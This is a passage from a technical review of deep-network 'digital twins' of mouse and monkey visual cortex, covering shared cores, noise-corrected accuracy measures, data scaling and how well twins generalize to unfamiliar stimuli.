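The frozen core mattered most for the MICrONS mouse, because each of its scans supplied only 33 to 53 minutes of training data. Models trained from scratch on single scans reached median normalized correlations of 0.48 to 0.65, while those using the frozen core reached 0.58 to 0.76. Nobody can record from that mouse again, so the twin is the only way to estimate how its neurons would have responded to a new video. Wang and colleagues have publicly released the version of this twin with attention, along with tutorials for fitting the frozen core to other mice. It can run on an ordinary computer, though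 they recommend a graphics card.

Mineault and colleagues describe the hope that a well-trained core captures "a kind of average sensory system". The transfer results support this for mice of one genetically modified line, recorded in one laboratory with the same technique. They are much weaker evidence for other strains, and weaker still for other species. If a new animal's neurons respond to something that no combination of the frozen core's 512 features can express, no amount of extra data will fix the prediction unless the researchers retrain the core.

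### Cores borrowed from image recognition

Because monkey recordings cover so few neurons, many researchers use a task-trained core, taken from a network already trained to recognise images, and fit only the readouts to the recordings. A data-driven core, like the one in the mouse twin, learns its features from neural recordings alone.

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues compared the two approaches on 166 neurons in macaque V1. The monkeys viewed 1,450 photographs and four artificial textures based on each one. For the task-trained core, the team used VGG-19, a network trained to sort more than a million photographs into 1,000 categories. They tried each of its 16 convolutional layers and found that the fifth predicted V1 best. For the data-driven core, they trained a three-layer convolutional network on the monkeys' responses. They also fitted two older kinds of model, one that applies a single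 filter to the image and one built from a fixed bank of edge detectors.

| Model of macaque V1 | Shared parameters fitted to the recordings | Parameters per neuron | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single filter | None | 1,601 | 16.3% |
| Bank of edge detectors | None | 5,545 | 45.6% |
| Data-driven core | 23,936 | 867 | 49.8% |
| Task-trained core (VGG-19) | 512 | 25,601 | 51.6% |

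Explainable variance is the part of the variation in a neuron's responses that the image causes. By this measure, the two deep networks performed almost equally well, and only modestly better than the edge detectors. With a fifth of the training images, the VGG-19 model did just as well, but the data-driven model did substantially worse. The researchers concluded that more recordings would probably improve the data-driven core but not the VGG-19 core, whose features don't match V1 closely enough.

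The readout from the borrowed core had so many weights per neuron that it also needed strict limits. The team penalised large and scattered weights, so that each neuron drew on a few features from one part of the image. Without those penalties, the explained share fell from 52% to 33%.

In mice, where data are more plentiful, the data-driven approach has mostly prevailed. In *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning*, Deng, Schwendeman and Guan (2024) cite earlier evidence that pretraining on images offered little benefit in mice. Their model came first in the part of the 2022 Sensorium competition that gave entrants only the images, without eye data. Its core was data-driven, but they also gave it the locations of objects in each image, found by an object detector trained on labelled photographs. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained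 copies raised the correlation by about 5%, more than the changes to the input and the network did for a single copy.

The data-driven core can be a transformer instead of a convolutional network. *V1T* (2023) used one for mouse V1, and Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, trained a much larger one from scratch on recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. OmniMouse gives each neuron a learned code of 128 numbers instead of a separate list of readout weights, and the network uses that code to select the information relevant to the neuron. During training, the researchers hid parts of the data in 119 different patterns, so the same model can predict responses from video, forecast them from past activity, or infer an animal's behaviour from its neurons. The relevant measure for the safety proposals is how well the model predicts responses from video alone, because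 a model that can also use the activity of neighbouring neurons may predict a cell accurately without having captured how the cell responds to an image.

### What the core was trained to do matters more in V4

A pretrained core keeps the features it learned in its original training. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They froze 23 networks that had the same architecture and were trained on the same images but for different tasks, such as classifying scenes, estimating depth or finding edges. They then fitted the same kind of readout from each network to 342 neurons in V1 and 202 in V4.

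The training task made little difference for V1. Networks trained to estimate depth or to divide an image into regions did about equally well, with correlations of about 0.69 between predicted and average recorded responses. For V4, networks trained to classify scenes (0.412) or objects (0.409) did best, while a network trained to find edges did no better than an untrained one. Accuracy was lower overall in V4. The researchers suggest this is partly because the monkeys saw the images back to back, so each response carried traces of the previous image that a model of single images can't account for.

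They also tested several well-known networks trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection that the monkeys' images came from. The best of these for V4, at 0.479, was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against very small changes to the image. This is partly why such a network is now the standard V4 core. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) and *Letting the neural code speak* both used one without changing it. For V1, both studies started with the first layer of ConvNeXt, another image-recognition network, and adjusted it to fit the recordings.

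There is only weak evidence that V4 and adversarially trained networks represent images in similar ways. Such a similarity would support the idea of copying robustness from the brain. But networks trained to withstand larger changes to images predicted V4 less well, and in V1 the adversarially trained network only tied with VGG-19, which had no such training. To find out what the V4 neurons contribute, researchers would need to compare twins whose cores had no adversarial training, ideally including one trained only on neural data. That core would probably be much less accurate, because it would have only a few hundred V4 neurons to learn from.

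## How accuracy is measured and how it grows with data

A neuron's responses to the same image vary, so the plain correlation between predicted and recorded responses is hard to interpret. In *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) point out that a correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a rather poor model of a reliable one. Neuroscientists therefore estimate how much of a neuron's activity any model could predict from the stimulus, and score the twin against that limit, known as the noise ceiling.

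### Explainable variance, FEVE and normalized correlation

The variance of a neuron's responses measures how widely they spread around their average. The images cause some of this variance, called explainable variance, and the rest is noise. To measure the noise, researchers show some images several times and calculate how much the responses to each image vary. They then subtract the noise from the total variance to get the explainable variance.

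The fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE, is

FEVE = 1 − (prediction error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

where the prediction error is the average squared difference between predicted and recorded responses. A perfect model's error equals the noise variance, which gives a FEVE of 1. A model that always predicts the neuron's average response has an error equal to the total variance and scores 0.

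For a neuron with a total variance of 10, a noise variance of 6 and a prediction error of 7, the ordinary R-squared is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. The model looks poor because R-squared doesn't correct for noise. Only 4 units of the variance are explainable, and the model misses just 1 of them (7 − 6), so its fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

The formula for the other common score, normalized correlation, is

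normalized correlation = *r* / *r*(max), with *r*(max) = √(explainable variance / (explainable variance + noise variance/*n*))

Here *n* is the number of repeats the researchers averaged before comparing the responses with the predictions. With a single showing, the example neuron's ceiling is √(4/10), or 0.63. If the predictions are calibrated (responses average 2 whenever the model predicts 2, and so on), the raw correlation is √0.30, or 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by 0.63 gives a normalized correlation of 0.87, which is the square root of the FEVE.

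Averaging ten repeats cuts the noise variance from 6 to 0.6 and raises the raw correlation from 0.55 to 0.81, although neither the neuron nor the model has changed. The ceiling also rises, to 0.93, so the normalized correlation stays at 0.87. Raw correlations from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the neurons were equally noisy and the researchers averaged the same number of repeats.

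FEVE and normalized correlation can differ sharply when predictions have the wrong scale. Suppose the model in the example exaggerated every rise and fall around the neuron's average by a factor of two. The normalized correlation would still be 0.87, because correlation does not depend on scale, but the prediction error would rise to 10 and the FEVE would drop to 0. Schoppe and colleagues prefer normalized correlation because errors of scale are easy to fix, whereas missing the pattern of responses is a deeper problem. They also found that a few very low scores can distort the average of a measure closely related to FEVE. Across 77 neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets, that average was 15%, but it rose to over 19% when they counted negative scores as zero.

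### How to read a published score

The most common mistake is to read a normalized correlation as a percentage of variance. For well-calibrated predictions, the share of explainable variance captured is the square of the normalized correlation, so a score of 0.7 means about half. The median of 0.65 that Wang and colleagues reached in new mice corresponds to about 42%. *TRIBE* (2025), which models human brain scans, reports a normalized correlation of 0.54 and describes it as capturing 54% of explainable variance, but the square is roughly 29%. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* also calls the normalized correlation a "fraction of variation", which overstates a model's accuracy.

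The ceiling is also only an estimate. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the usual ways of calculating it. If a neuron's underlying response to an image changes between repeats, perhaps because the image has become familiar, the standard formulas treat the change as noise. This makes the estimated ceiling too low and the normalized score too high, though the bias shrinks with more repeats. For cells with weak signals and few test stimuli, the estimated ceiling tends to be too high instead. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) notes that random noise can push a normalized correlation above 1.

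Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the uncorrected score to the normalized one when researchers suspect that the ceiling is too low. For the example neuron with ten repeats, the range would be 0.81 to 0.87. The team tested their analysis on brain scans and on EEG, which measures electrical activity through the scalp, so nobody knows how large the bias is for twins of single neurons.

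An average score also depends on which neurons the researchers include. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 and kept the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images. This choice is defensible, since FEVE means little for a neuron with almost no explainable variance, but the result describes only about half of the recorded neurons. Selecting neurons by how well the twin predicts them is riskier, because it can raise the average without improving any predictions. If half the neurons score 0.8 and half score 0.2, the average is 0.5, and dropping the lower-scoring half raises it to 0.8. *Letting the neural code speak* selected neurons this way, which is reasonable for its purpose of studying cells with trustworthy predictions.

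### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues used published results to estimate how much data a good twin would take. They gathered average scores from ten studies of mouse V1, macaque V1 and macaque V4, and squared any correlations to put them on roughly the same scale as FEVE. In each area, a simple curve described how accuracy grew:

FEVE = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

In this formula, *t* is the recording time, *a* sets how fast accuracy grows and *c* shifts the curve left or right. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), called a sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gains from more recording time shrink quickly as FEVE approaches 1. With *a* = 1, quadrupling the recording time raises FEVE from 0.5 to 0.8, and quadrupling it again raises FEVE only to 0.94.

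They then extended the curves to a FEVE of 0.8, which gave projected recording times of 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4. A single session with Neuropixels probes is therefore just long enough for macaque V1. V4 would need electrodes that stay in place for days, or imaging that can find the same cells on different days.

There is some theory behind the curve. For a neuron whose response is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, the roadmap derives

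FEVE ≈ *N* / (*N* + *Mq*)

where *N* is the number of recorded responses, *M* is the number of readout weights and *q* is the noise variance divided by the explainable variance. This is the same sigmoid written another way. For the example neuron, *q* is 6/4, or 1.5. If its readout had 100 weights, 150 responses would give a FEVE of 0.5 and 600 would give 0.8. A noisier neuron or a larger readout needs proportionally more data.

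The projections are much less reliable than the derivation, and Mineault and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons. The studies used different stimuli and processed their data differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. All but one used still images, and films probably take more data because the readout has more to learn. The test stimuli also closely resembled the training stimuli, so these are best-case figures. However, choosing more informative images, or designing them during the experiment, might reduce the time needed.

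The curves also partly reflect differences between laboratories' methods, because only five of the ten studies systematically varied the amount of training data. Squaring a correlation approximates FEVE only if the original study corrected for noise; otherwise the result is too low. I would therefore treat the 3, 8 and 26 hours as order-of-magnitude estimates and put more weight on the ranking of V4 as harder than V1.

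### Why the core is the bottleneck

The derivation assumes that the core already supplies the right features. If it supplied only pixel brightnesses, for example, no readout could reproduce a V1 neuron that responds to an edge at a particular angle even when the edge shifts slightly. Mineault and colleagues simulated this by hiding some of the features that drove an artificial neuron, and found that accuracy followed

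FEVE = *R*²(core) × σ(*a* log *t* + *b* log *R*²(core) + *c*)

where *R*²(core) is the share of explainable variance that the core's features could explain with unlimited data. If it is 0.6, FEVE can never exceed 0.6. A bad core also slows learning, because the part of the response it can't express acts as extra noise while the readout is being fitted.

They found that the formula closely matched the mouse V1 experiments in *Generalization in data-driven models of primary visual cortex*, which had fitted readouts to several fixed cores of varying quality. To cover cores that are still learning, they assumed that *R*²(core) follows its own sigmoid as a function of recording time multiplied by the number of neurons. The fitted slope was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core.

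Those slopes imply that raising the readout's part of the formula from 0.5 to 0.8 requires multiplying the data by about 3.4, while raising the core's part by the same amount requires multiplying it by about 10,000. The core needs far more examples because it has to learn all the nonlinear processing, but those examples can come from any number of neurons and animals.

The figure of 10,000 comes from five parameters fitted to one study's curves, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. The formula also assumes that a core approaches perfection given enough data, which won't happen if its architecture can't represent what the cortex computes. Still, the broad conclusion seems right to most builders, and it is why they pool recordings. Mineault and colleagues tentatively expect that, with a rich shared core, two to three hours of recording in a single session will be enough to model individual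 neurons well, though higher areas may be an exception.

### OmniMouse: more data or bigger models?

OmniMouse, which Willeke and colleagues released in April 2026, is the largest test of pooling data so far. Its dataset contains more than 150 billion samples of neural activity, recorded in 323 imaging sessions from mice that watched films, sports footage, photographs and artificial patterns. The dataset includes 2.3 million neurons, but some cells are counted more than once.

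The team trained models with roughly 1, 5, 20, 80 and 300 million parameters, not counting another 779 million that describe individual neurons, sessions and animals. To measure the effect of data, they also trained three of the sizes on nested sets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions. Using the same seven mice each time, they tested how well every model predicted one second of activity in 3,072 neurons per session from different combinations of inputs, or inferred running speed, pupil size and gaze from neural activity.

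| Correlation with single recordings | 5 million parameters, 8 sessions | 5 million parameters, 323 sessions | 300 million parameters, 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent activity | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Recent activity and video | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 256 other neurons | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 256 other neurons and video | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Behaviour from neural activity | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

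On the tasks that included video, forty times as much data helped far more than a model sixty times the size. In predicting neural activity, models got nearly all the benefit of size by 80 million parameters, and larger ones levelled off or overfitted. More data kept helping, and on tasks with video the 80-million-parameter model was still improving past 100 sessions. Larger models needed a minimum amount of data to beat smaller ones, but then gained more from each increase in data. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data is the main limit, whereas in language models, enormous datasets have usually made model size the main driver of progress.

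The effect of data may be somewhat overstated, because for three of the seven test mice, the larger training sets also included more sessions from the same animal. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra data on those mice rather than from a better general model of mouse vision.

Results from the 2023 Sensorium competition also suggest that the gains from more data are modest for a twin's basic job of predicting responses from video and behaviour. A 5-million-parameter OmniMouse trained only on the competition's ten mice scored 0.295. An 80-million-parameter version, with a frozen core pretrained on the much larger dataset, scored 0.313. When the team averaged the predictions of five copies of each, both scored 0.327. Pretraining on far more data gave no advantage over averaging several small models, at least on stimuli like those in training.

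Willeke and colleagues hope that richer datasets might eventually produce sudden jumps in ability, as some researchers have reported in language models. This is a guess by analogy, because their own curves are smooth.

### Do the two analyses agree?

OmniMouse can't confirm the roadmap's projection of 8 hours for mouse V1 because its scores are correlations with single recordings, uncorrected for noise. Converting them to FEVE requires knowing how noisy the neurons were. A correlation of 0.33 means that a calibrated model explains about 11% of the total variance. The FEVE would be about 0.73 if the stimulus caused 15% of the total variance, but about 0.27 if it caused 40%. Several OmniMouse tasks also give the model other neurons' activity, which can help it predict variation that FEVE would count as noise.

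In both analyses, better cores require much more data. With the roadmap's slope of 0.15, forty times the data would raise a core's limit from 0.5 to about 0.64, and the correlation by about 13%. In the table, the same increase in data raised the neural correlations by 12% to 30%. These gains are broadly similar, but the tasks differ too much for a proper test.

The roadmap's formulas measure data in hours and neurons, as if every hour were equally informative. Willeke and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that their visual stimuli were too alike, and call for more varied stimuli and richer tasks as well as larger recordings. *iBrain* (2026), which trained a model on electrode recordings from inside the brain, also suggests that much of the data it added was redundant. Going from 500 to 7,160 hours of recordings raised the model's R-squared on one benchmark from 0.882 to 0.914, with smaller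 gains after 2,000 hours. If that also holds for visual cortex, another thousand hours of similar film clips would improve a twin less than a smaller set of images unlike any in its training data.

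## How well twins predict responses to unfamiliar images and videos

Researchers usually score a twin on new images or videos of the same kind as its training data. Someone studying robustness would instead test it on altered photographs, noise, abstract textures and other inputs that make artificial networks fail. If the twin predicts responses to these inputs poorly, researchers could mistake an error in the model for a discovery about the brain.

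Searching for extreme cases makes prediction errors more likely. Suppose a researcher screens a million altered images and keeps the hundred that most change the twin's prediction of a neuron's response. Some of them will change the real neuron's response, but the search also favours images on which the twin is badly wrong. A good average score on ordinary images doesn't rule out such errors.

### Mouse twins on simple patterns

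The best evidence that twins can generalize comes from Wang and colleagues, whose mouse twin learned only from natural video. They tested it on five other kinds of stimulus, none of which they had used to train the shared core or the parts fitted to each new mouse:

- still photographs
- drifting Gabors, which are moving patches of soft-edged stripes
- blurred dots that flash on the screen
- pink noise, a cloudy random pattern that the researchers gave an orientation and a direction of motion
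- fields of dots that drift together

Twins with the pretrained core predicted responses to Gabors with a median normalized correlation above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of the new mouse's responses to natural video. Twins trained from scratch needed more than an hour of data to do the same. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the explainable variance, but the model had not been trained on Gabors, and earlier video models had predicted responses to artificial patterns poorly.

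Wang and colleagues also checked whether the twin reproduced properties that neuroscientists have measured in visual neurons for decades. They showed the drifting noise to three mice, recording about 30,000 neurons in four visual areas, and ran the same noise through each mouse's twin. They then compared each neuron's preferred orientation in the recordings with its preferred orientation in the twin. Among the 11% of neurons that were strongly selective in the twin, the two differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43% of neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for random guessing. The twin also predicted the preferred position of strongly tuned neurons to within about 2 degrees of the visual field, although most neurons were not very selective for the flashing dots used in that test.

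These are impressive results for a model that learned from videos. They cover the easier cases, though, because the researchers chose neurons that the twin predicted would be selective, so the comparison would omit any that it wrongly treated as unselective. Finding the peak of a neuron's tuning curve is also easier than predicting its response to every pattern, since a twin can locate the peak correctly but get its height wrong.

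### The Sensorium competition

Sensorium is a public benchmark for twins of mouse V1. Its organisers release recordings for training, withhold the responses to some test stimuli, and score teams' predictions. The 2022 edition used still images. *Retrospective for the Dynamic Sensorium Competition*, by Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues, describes the 2023 edition, for which the organisers recorded 78,853 neurons in ten mice and provided an hour of natural video per mouse for training. The main track tested models on new natural videos, and a bonus track used the same five kinds of unfamiliar stimulus as Wang and colleagues. The test data came from five of the ten mice.

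The table gives correlations with single recordings, uncorrected for noise. The last column is the squared correlation on unfamiliar stimuli as a share of the squared correlation on natural video.

| Model | Natural video | Unfamiliar stimuli | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent baseline | 0.106 | 0.059 | 31% |
| Baseline averaging 14 models | 0.197 | 0.129 | 43% |
| ViV1T (third place) | 0.243 | 0.178 | 54% |
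| Dynamic-V1FM (second place) | 0.265 | 0.183 | 48% |
| DwiseNeuro (first place) | 0.291 | 0.221 | 58% |
| OmniMouse, 80 million parameters (2026) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 83% |

Every model did worse on the unfamiliar stimuli. The winner beat the strongest baseline by 48% on natural video and by about 70% on the bonus track, which used unfamiliar stimuli. Turishcheva and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging because it suggests that better models of natural scenes also generalize better. The relationship is loose, though, since Dynamic-V1FM was clearly ahead of ViV1T on natural video but barely ahead on the unfamiliar stimuli.

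Noise could explain part of the drop if the unfamiliar stimuli drove the neurons less reliably, but it probably isn't the main cause. When the organisers averaged the neurons' responses over ten showings of each stimulus, which removes much of the noise, the winning model's correlation with the responses was 0.542 on natural video and 0.429 on the unfamiliar stimuli. Averaging therefore raised the squared correlation on unfamiliar stimuli only from 58% to 63% of its value on natural video.

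All three winning teams also let information from distant parts of the video frame interact before it reached a neuron's readout. The organisers could not tell whether this captured real visual context or a more global signal, such as the animal's level of activity. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the brain's visual processing.

The bonus track is a slightly easier test than its name suggests. For the five mice outside the test set, the organisers also released responses to the unfamiliar stimuli, so a team's shared core could have learned from them. OmniMouse had a larger advantage, because Willeke and colleagues pretrained it on recordings that included Gabors, flashing dots, pink noise and moving dots. It improved on the 2023 winner's bonus score by about 36% and main score by about 14%, which is the pattern to expect if much of the gain came from training on these kinds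 of stimulus. If so, the way to improve predictions is to record responses to unusual stimuli and train on them, which works only for the kinds that researchers think of in advance.

### Monkey twins on abstract patterns and unusually coloured photographs

Predictions are less accurate in the higher visual areas of monkeys. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) uses existing V4 recordings from three macaques. The monkeys had viewed 640 grey-scale images of objects, such as cars, faces and fruit, on random photographic backgrounds. They had also viewed abstract patterns that an earlier team had designed with a model to drive particular V4 sites. Each image appeared at least 31 times, so the averaged responses contain little noise.

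Ren and Bashivan froze 38 vision networks and fitted linear readouts using only the object images. With ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, as the core, predictions for new object images correlated above 0.6 with the recordings at 85% of sites, and no site fell below 0.4. On the abstract patterns, only 38% of sites exceeded 0.6, and 40% fell below 0.4. A typical network's correlation was about 0.78 on the objects and 0.49 on the patterns, so its squared correlation on the patterns was roughly 39% of its value on the objects.

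They then looked for what distinguished the networks that generalized better. How well a network recognised objects in sketches, paintings or corrupted photographs did not predict how well it generalized. Adversarial training seemed to help. The five best networks on the abstract patterns had all undergone it, though a moderate amount worked better than a lot. This adds to the evidence that V4 and adversarially trained networks have something in common, and extends it beyond the ordinary photographs used in most earlier work. However, Momentum Contrast, a method of training on unlabelled images, also improved predictions for the patterns considerably, so making networks resistant to attack is not the only way to build a better V4 model.

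Models with nearly equal scores for a given site often disagreed about individual images. This matters a lot to someone who picks out one image because a particular twin predicts something interesting about it, though it would matter little to someone studying averages over thousands of images. Averaging the predictions of several networks raised the score on the patterns by only 1.6%.

Twins also fail on ordinary photographs with slightly unusual colours, which is more surprising than their loss of accuracy on abstract patterns. For *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024), Madan, Xiao and colleagues recorded from 640 electrodes, mostly in IT, in seven macaques over 109 sessions. The monkeys viewed 8,233 different natural images for 83 milliseconds at a time. For each session, the researchers ranked the images by one simple property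 at a time (saturation, hue, contrast, brightness or colour temperature), trained a linear readout on the lower three quarters and tested it on the top quarter. They did this with eight frozen networks and compared the results with those from a randomly chosen quarter.

The models kept between 20% and 66% of their squared, noise-corrected correlation. A vision transformer kept the least, when tested on highly saturated images. CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, kept the most, when tested on images with a high colour temperature. Accuracy also dropped when the researchers held out the quarter of images with the lowest values instead of the highest.

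Part of this drop may be statistical, because the most saturated quarter of a set of images varies less in saturation than a random quarter. If saturation affects a neuron's firing, its responses to those images will span a narrower range, and correlations tend to fall when the range narrows, even if the predictions are just as accurate. This is unlikely to account for a loss of 80%, but it makes the exact figures hard to interpret.

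Madan and colleagues also looked for a way to tell in advance when a model would fail. They described each image by the list of numbers that a pretrained ResNet-18 network computes for it. For each test image, they then found the training image with the smallest cosine distance,

distance = 1 − (*u*·*v*) / (|*u*||*v*|)

where *u* and *v* are the two lists. The distance is 0 when the lists are proportional to each other and 1 when they have nothing in common. The average distance had a rank correlation of −0.45 with accuracy across all their splits by colour and contrast, so models did worse on images further from the training set.

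A researcher could use this measure as a rough warning, but it would be least reliable for adversarial images because it depends on ResNet-18's response to the image. An alteration that barely changes that response would look safe, whatever it did to the monkey's neurons, and the measure might greatly overstate a tiny alteration designed to fool ResNet-18.

### How a readout can fail when its core is good enough

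Madan and colleagues point out that the photographs they used probably resembled those in the huge collections used to train the networks. The errors therefore more likely came from the readouts, which had been fitted to only a few monkeys' responses to a limited set of images. Ren and Bashivan found something similar in V4. When they fitted the readout to the abstract patterns instead, it predicted responses to other patterns better, but this barely carried over to the object images. The same core could describe the neurons' responses fairly well in either domain, with different readout weights for each.

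For example, suppose a core has two features, curves and fine texture, which always have equal strength in the training photographs, and the neuron responds only to curves. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 will fit the recordings perfectly. Ridge regression, the fitting method that Madan and colleagues used, penalizes large weights, so it gives each feature a weight of 0.5. The twin then makes perfect predictions for every photograph in which the two features have equal strength. But for a pattern with curves of strength 2 and no texture, the neuron responds with 2 while the twin predicts 1. For a pattern with texture of strength 2 and no curves, the neuron does not respond, but the twin still predicts 1.

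Fixing this requires images in which curves and texture vary independently, not more photographs of the same kind. Real cores have hundreds or thousands of features, many of which occur together in natural scenes, so a readout can be wrong in many ways that no test on natural images would reveal. There is a hint of this in Ren and Bashivan's data. At many V4 sites, the early layers of a network predicted responses to object images almost as well as the later layers did, but the later layers did much better on the abstract patterns.

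Computer vision has mostly handled unfamiliar images by training on more images of every kind, sometimes billions of them. Madan and colleagues consider this infeasible for neuroscience. At the pace of their experiment, showing a monkey a billion images once each would take at least five years without a break.

### Why the mouse and monkey results differ

The unfamiliar stimuli in the mouse studies were mostly simple. Natural video is full of edges, spots and movement in every direction, so a core that predicts V1 responses to films must already have learned most of what it needs for Gabors and drifting noise. The abstract patterns in the V4 study were a harder test because an earlier team had designed them to push neurons to unusual levels of activity. These differences between stimuli can't fully explain the results, because the IT models failed on unaltered photographs that most people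 would find far more ordinary than a Gabor.

Brain area probably matters too. Neurons in V4 and IT respond to more complicated combinations of features than V1 neurons do, which makes it easier to fit a readout to the wrong features. But the studies also used different kinds of twin. The mouse cores were trained on neural recordings, which ran to more than 900 minutes in Wang and colleagues' study. The monkey studies instead fitted linear readouts to frozen image-recognition networks, in one case using 640 object images. Madan and colleagues suggest that adjusting the networks to neural data might help. No study varied the brain area while keeping the type of model fixed, or the reverse, so these results can't show how much of the gap between mouse V1 and monkey IT is due to the cortex and how much to the models.

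The contrast between monkey and mouse twins looks larger than it is because the studies score predictions differently. Madan and colleagues report squared correlations, so their worst case of 20% would be about 45% in plain correlation. The Sensorium winner's plain correlation fell to 76% of its value on natural video, or 58% when squared. Even on a common scale, monkey twins seem to lose more accuracy than the better mouse twins.

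Models that predict human brain scans show a similar loss of accuracy. The correlation between *VIBE*'s (2025) predictions and measured brain responses fell from 0.32 on new episodes of a television series it had trained on to 0.21 on unfamiliar films. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* found that artificial images revealed differences between models that ordinary photographs did not.

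### What no current twin predicts

All these tests changed the stimulus and kept everything else about the experiment the same. Several of the proposed safety uses would need a twin to cope with other kinds of change, for which there is no comparable evidence:

- Responses during an active task. The mouse twins described so far come from animals with no task, and Turishcheva and colleagues list active behaviour among the things that a future benchmark should include. A twin fitted to an idle mouse may not predict the same neurons when the animal is searching for something or deciding what it has seen.
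- Responses after learning. A twin has no rule for how a neuron's preferences would shift if the animal learned that a certain pattern meant food, so researchers would have to record again and refit it.
- Responses when someone interferes with the circuit. An experimenter can silence a class of cells in a living mouse, but the training data contain no examples of a disrupted circuit from which a twin could learn the effect.
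- Responses to adversarial images that nobody has shown to the animal. The twin will output a number for any such image, but without a recording, no one can check it.

For adversarial images, a twin must also predict how a slight alteration to an image changes a neuron's response, which the usual scores do not measure. Suppose a neuron's average responses to different photographs have a standard deviation of 5 spikes, and a well-calibrated twin predicts them with a correlation of 0.8. Its typical error is then 3 spikes (5 × √(1 − 0.8²)). If a barely visible alteration changes the neuron's response by half a spike, that change is a sixth of the typical error. The twin might still predict the change correctly, because its errors on the original and altered images could be nearly equal and cancel out. A correlation across different photographs does not show whether they do. To find out, researchers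 would have to record the same neurons' responses to both versions of each image, with enough repeats to detect half a spike, and score the twin on the difference.

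## Whether an accurate twin works the way cortex does

A twin could predict every response correctly, even to altered images, and still compute those responses differently from the cortex. Some V1 neurons respond to an edge at a particular angle no matter which side of it is brighter. Let *x* be how strongly an image matches that edge, with a negative value when light and dark are swapped. One network might compute max(*x*, 0) in one unit and max(−*x*, 0) in another, then add them. Another might square *x* and take the square root. Both output |*x*| for every image, so researchers could not distinguish them by comparing their outputs with recordings of the neuron's responses. But if a researcher deletes the unit that computes max(−*x*, 0), the adding network stops responding to swapped edges and still responds to the others, which no deletion in the squaring network can cause.

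More often, two models agree on the images that researchers have tried and differ on others. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. The network would label the photographs as people do but rely on cues that people never notice. Researchers could expose this by testing it on the right images. To tell the two edge detectors apart, they would have to look inside them or interfere with their workings.

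Anyone who hopes to learn from a twin how the cortex achieves robustness therefore has to check its insides as well as its predictions.

### Examining the Stanford twin like an animal

In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied Wang and colleagues' twin much as a physiologist would study a mouse. They showed it moving stripes and drifting fields of dots or lines, recorded 2,000 units at each of several stages, and compared the results with earlier recordings from the retina and V1 of other mice.

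They drew two kinds of map. In a decoding manifold, each point is a stimulus, and stimuli that produce similar activity across the population lie close together. In an encoding manifold, each point is a neuron or unit, and those that respond to the same stimuli with similar timing lie close together.

The twin separates different kinds of pattern later in its processing than the mouse does. In the decoding manifolds for the mouse, they formed clear clusters even in the retina. They were mixed together in the twin's first convolutional layer and separated well only in its recurrent stage, which combines information over time.

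The encoding manifolds showed a larger difference. Retinal neurons form clusters that match known cell types, while V1 neurons form a continuum. The units in the twin's final feature maps, which the readouts combine into predictions, formed isolated clusters. Nearly every cluster came from a single map, and its units responded almost identically, whereas even retinal cells of one type vary more than that. The predicted responses formed a continuum like V1's, although too many of them were brief bursts. The twin seems to produce V1's variety at the last step, by combining many feature maps that are each nearly uniform.

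The early layers also contained a group of units that responded strongly to everything, which has no counterpart in the retina. Bertram and colleagues traced this group to the padding that convolutional networks add around the edges of an image. Someone using the twin to study the brain could easily have mistaken this artefact for a discovery about the brain.

### Tubularity

The team also represented the population's changing activity during each stimulus as a path through a space with one axis per unit. In the mouse, paths for similar stimuli ran together in bundles, like wires in a tube, and the team devised two scores to measure this "tubularity".

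The tightness score measures how far the paths in a bundle stray from their average. If *x*(*u*) is a path, *c*(*u*) the average path, and *u* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the distance is

*r*(*u*) = |*x*(*u*) − *c*(*u*)|

The score is a high percentile of these distances, averaged along the bundle and adjusted for the bundle's length, so a low score means a tight bundle.

The crossings score counts places where two paths come close while heading in different directions. It weights each encounter by

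1 − (τ₁·τ₂)²

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the directions of travel, as arrows of length 1. Parallel paths get a weight of 0, paths at 60 degrees get 0.75, and paths at right angles get 1.

The table also shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified which of 11 patterns the twin was shown, and an average of four standard measures of similarity to V1.

| Stage | Pattern identified | Similarity to V1 | Tightness | Crossings (millionths) |
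|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin: first convolutional layer | 41% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 287 |
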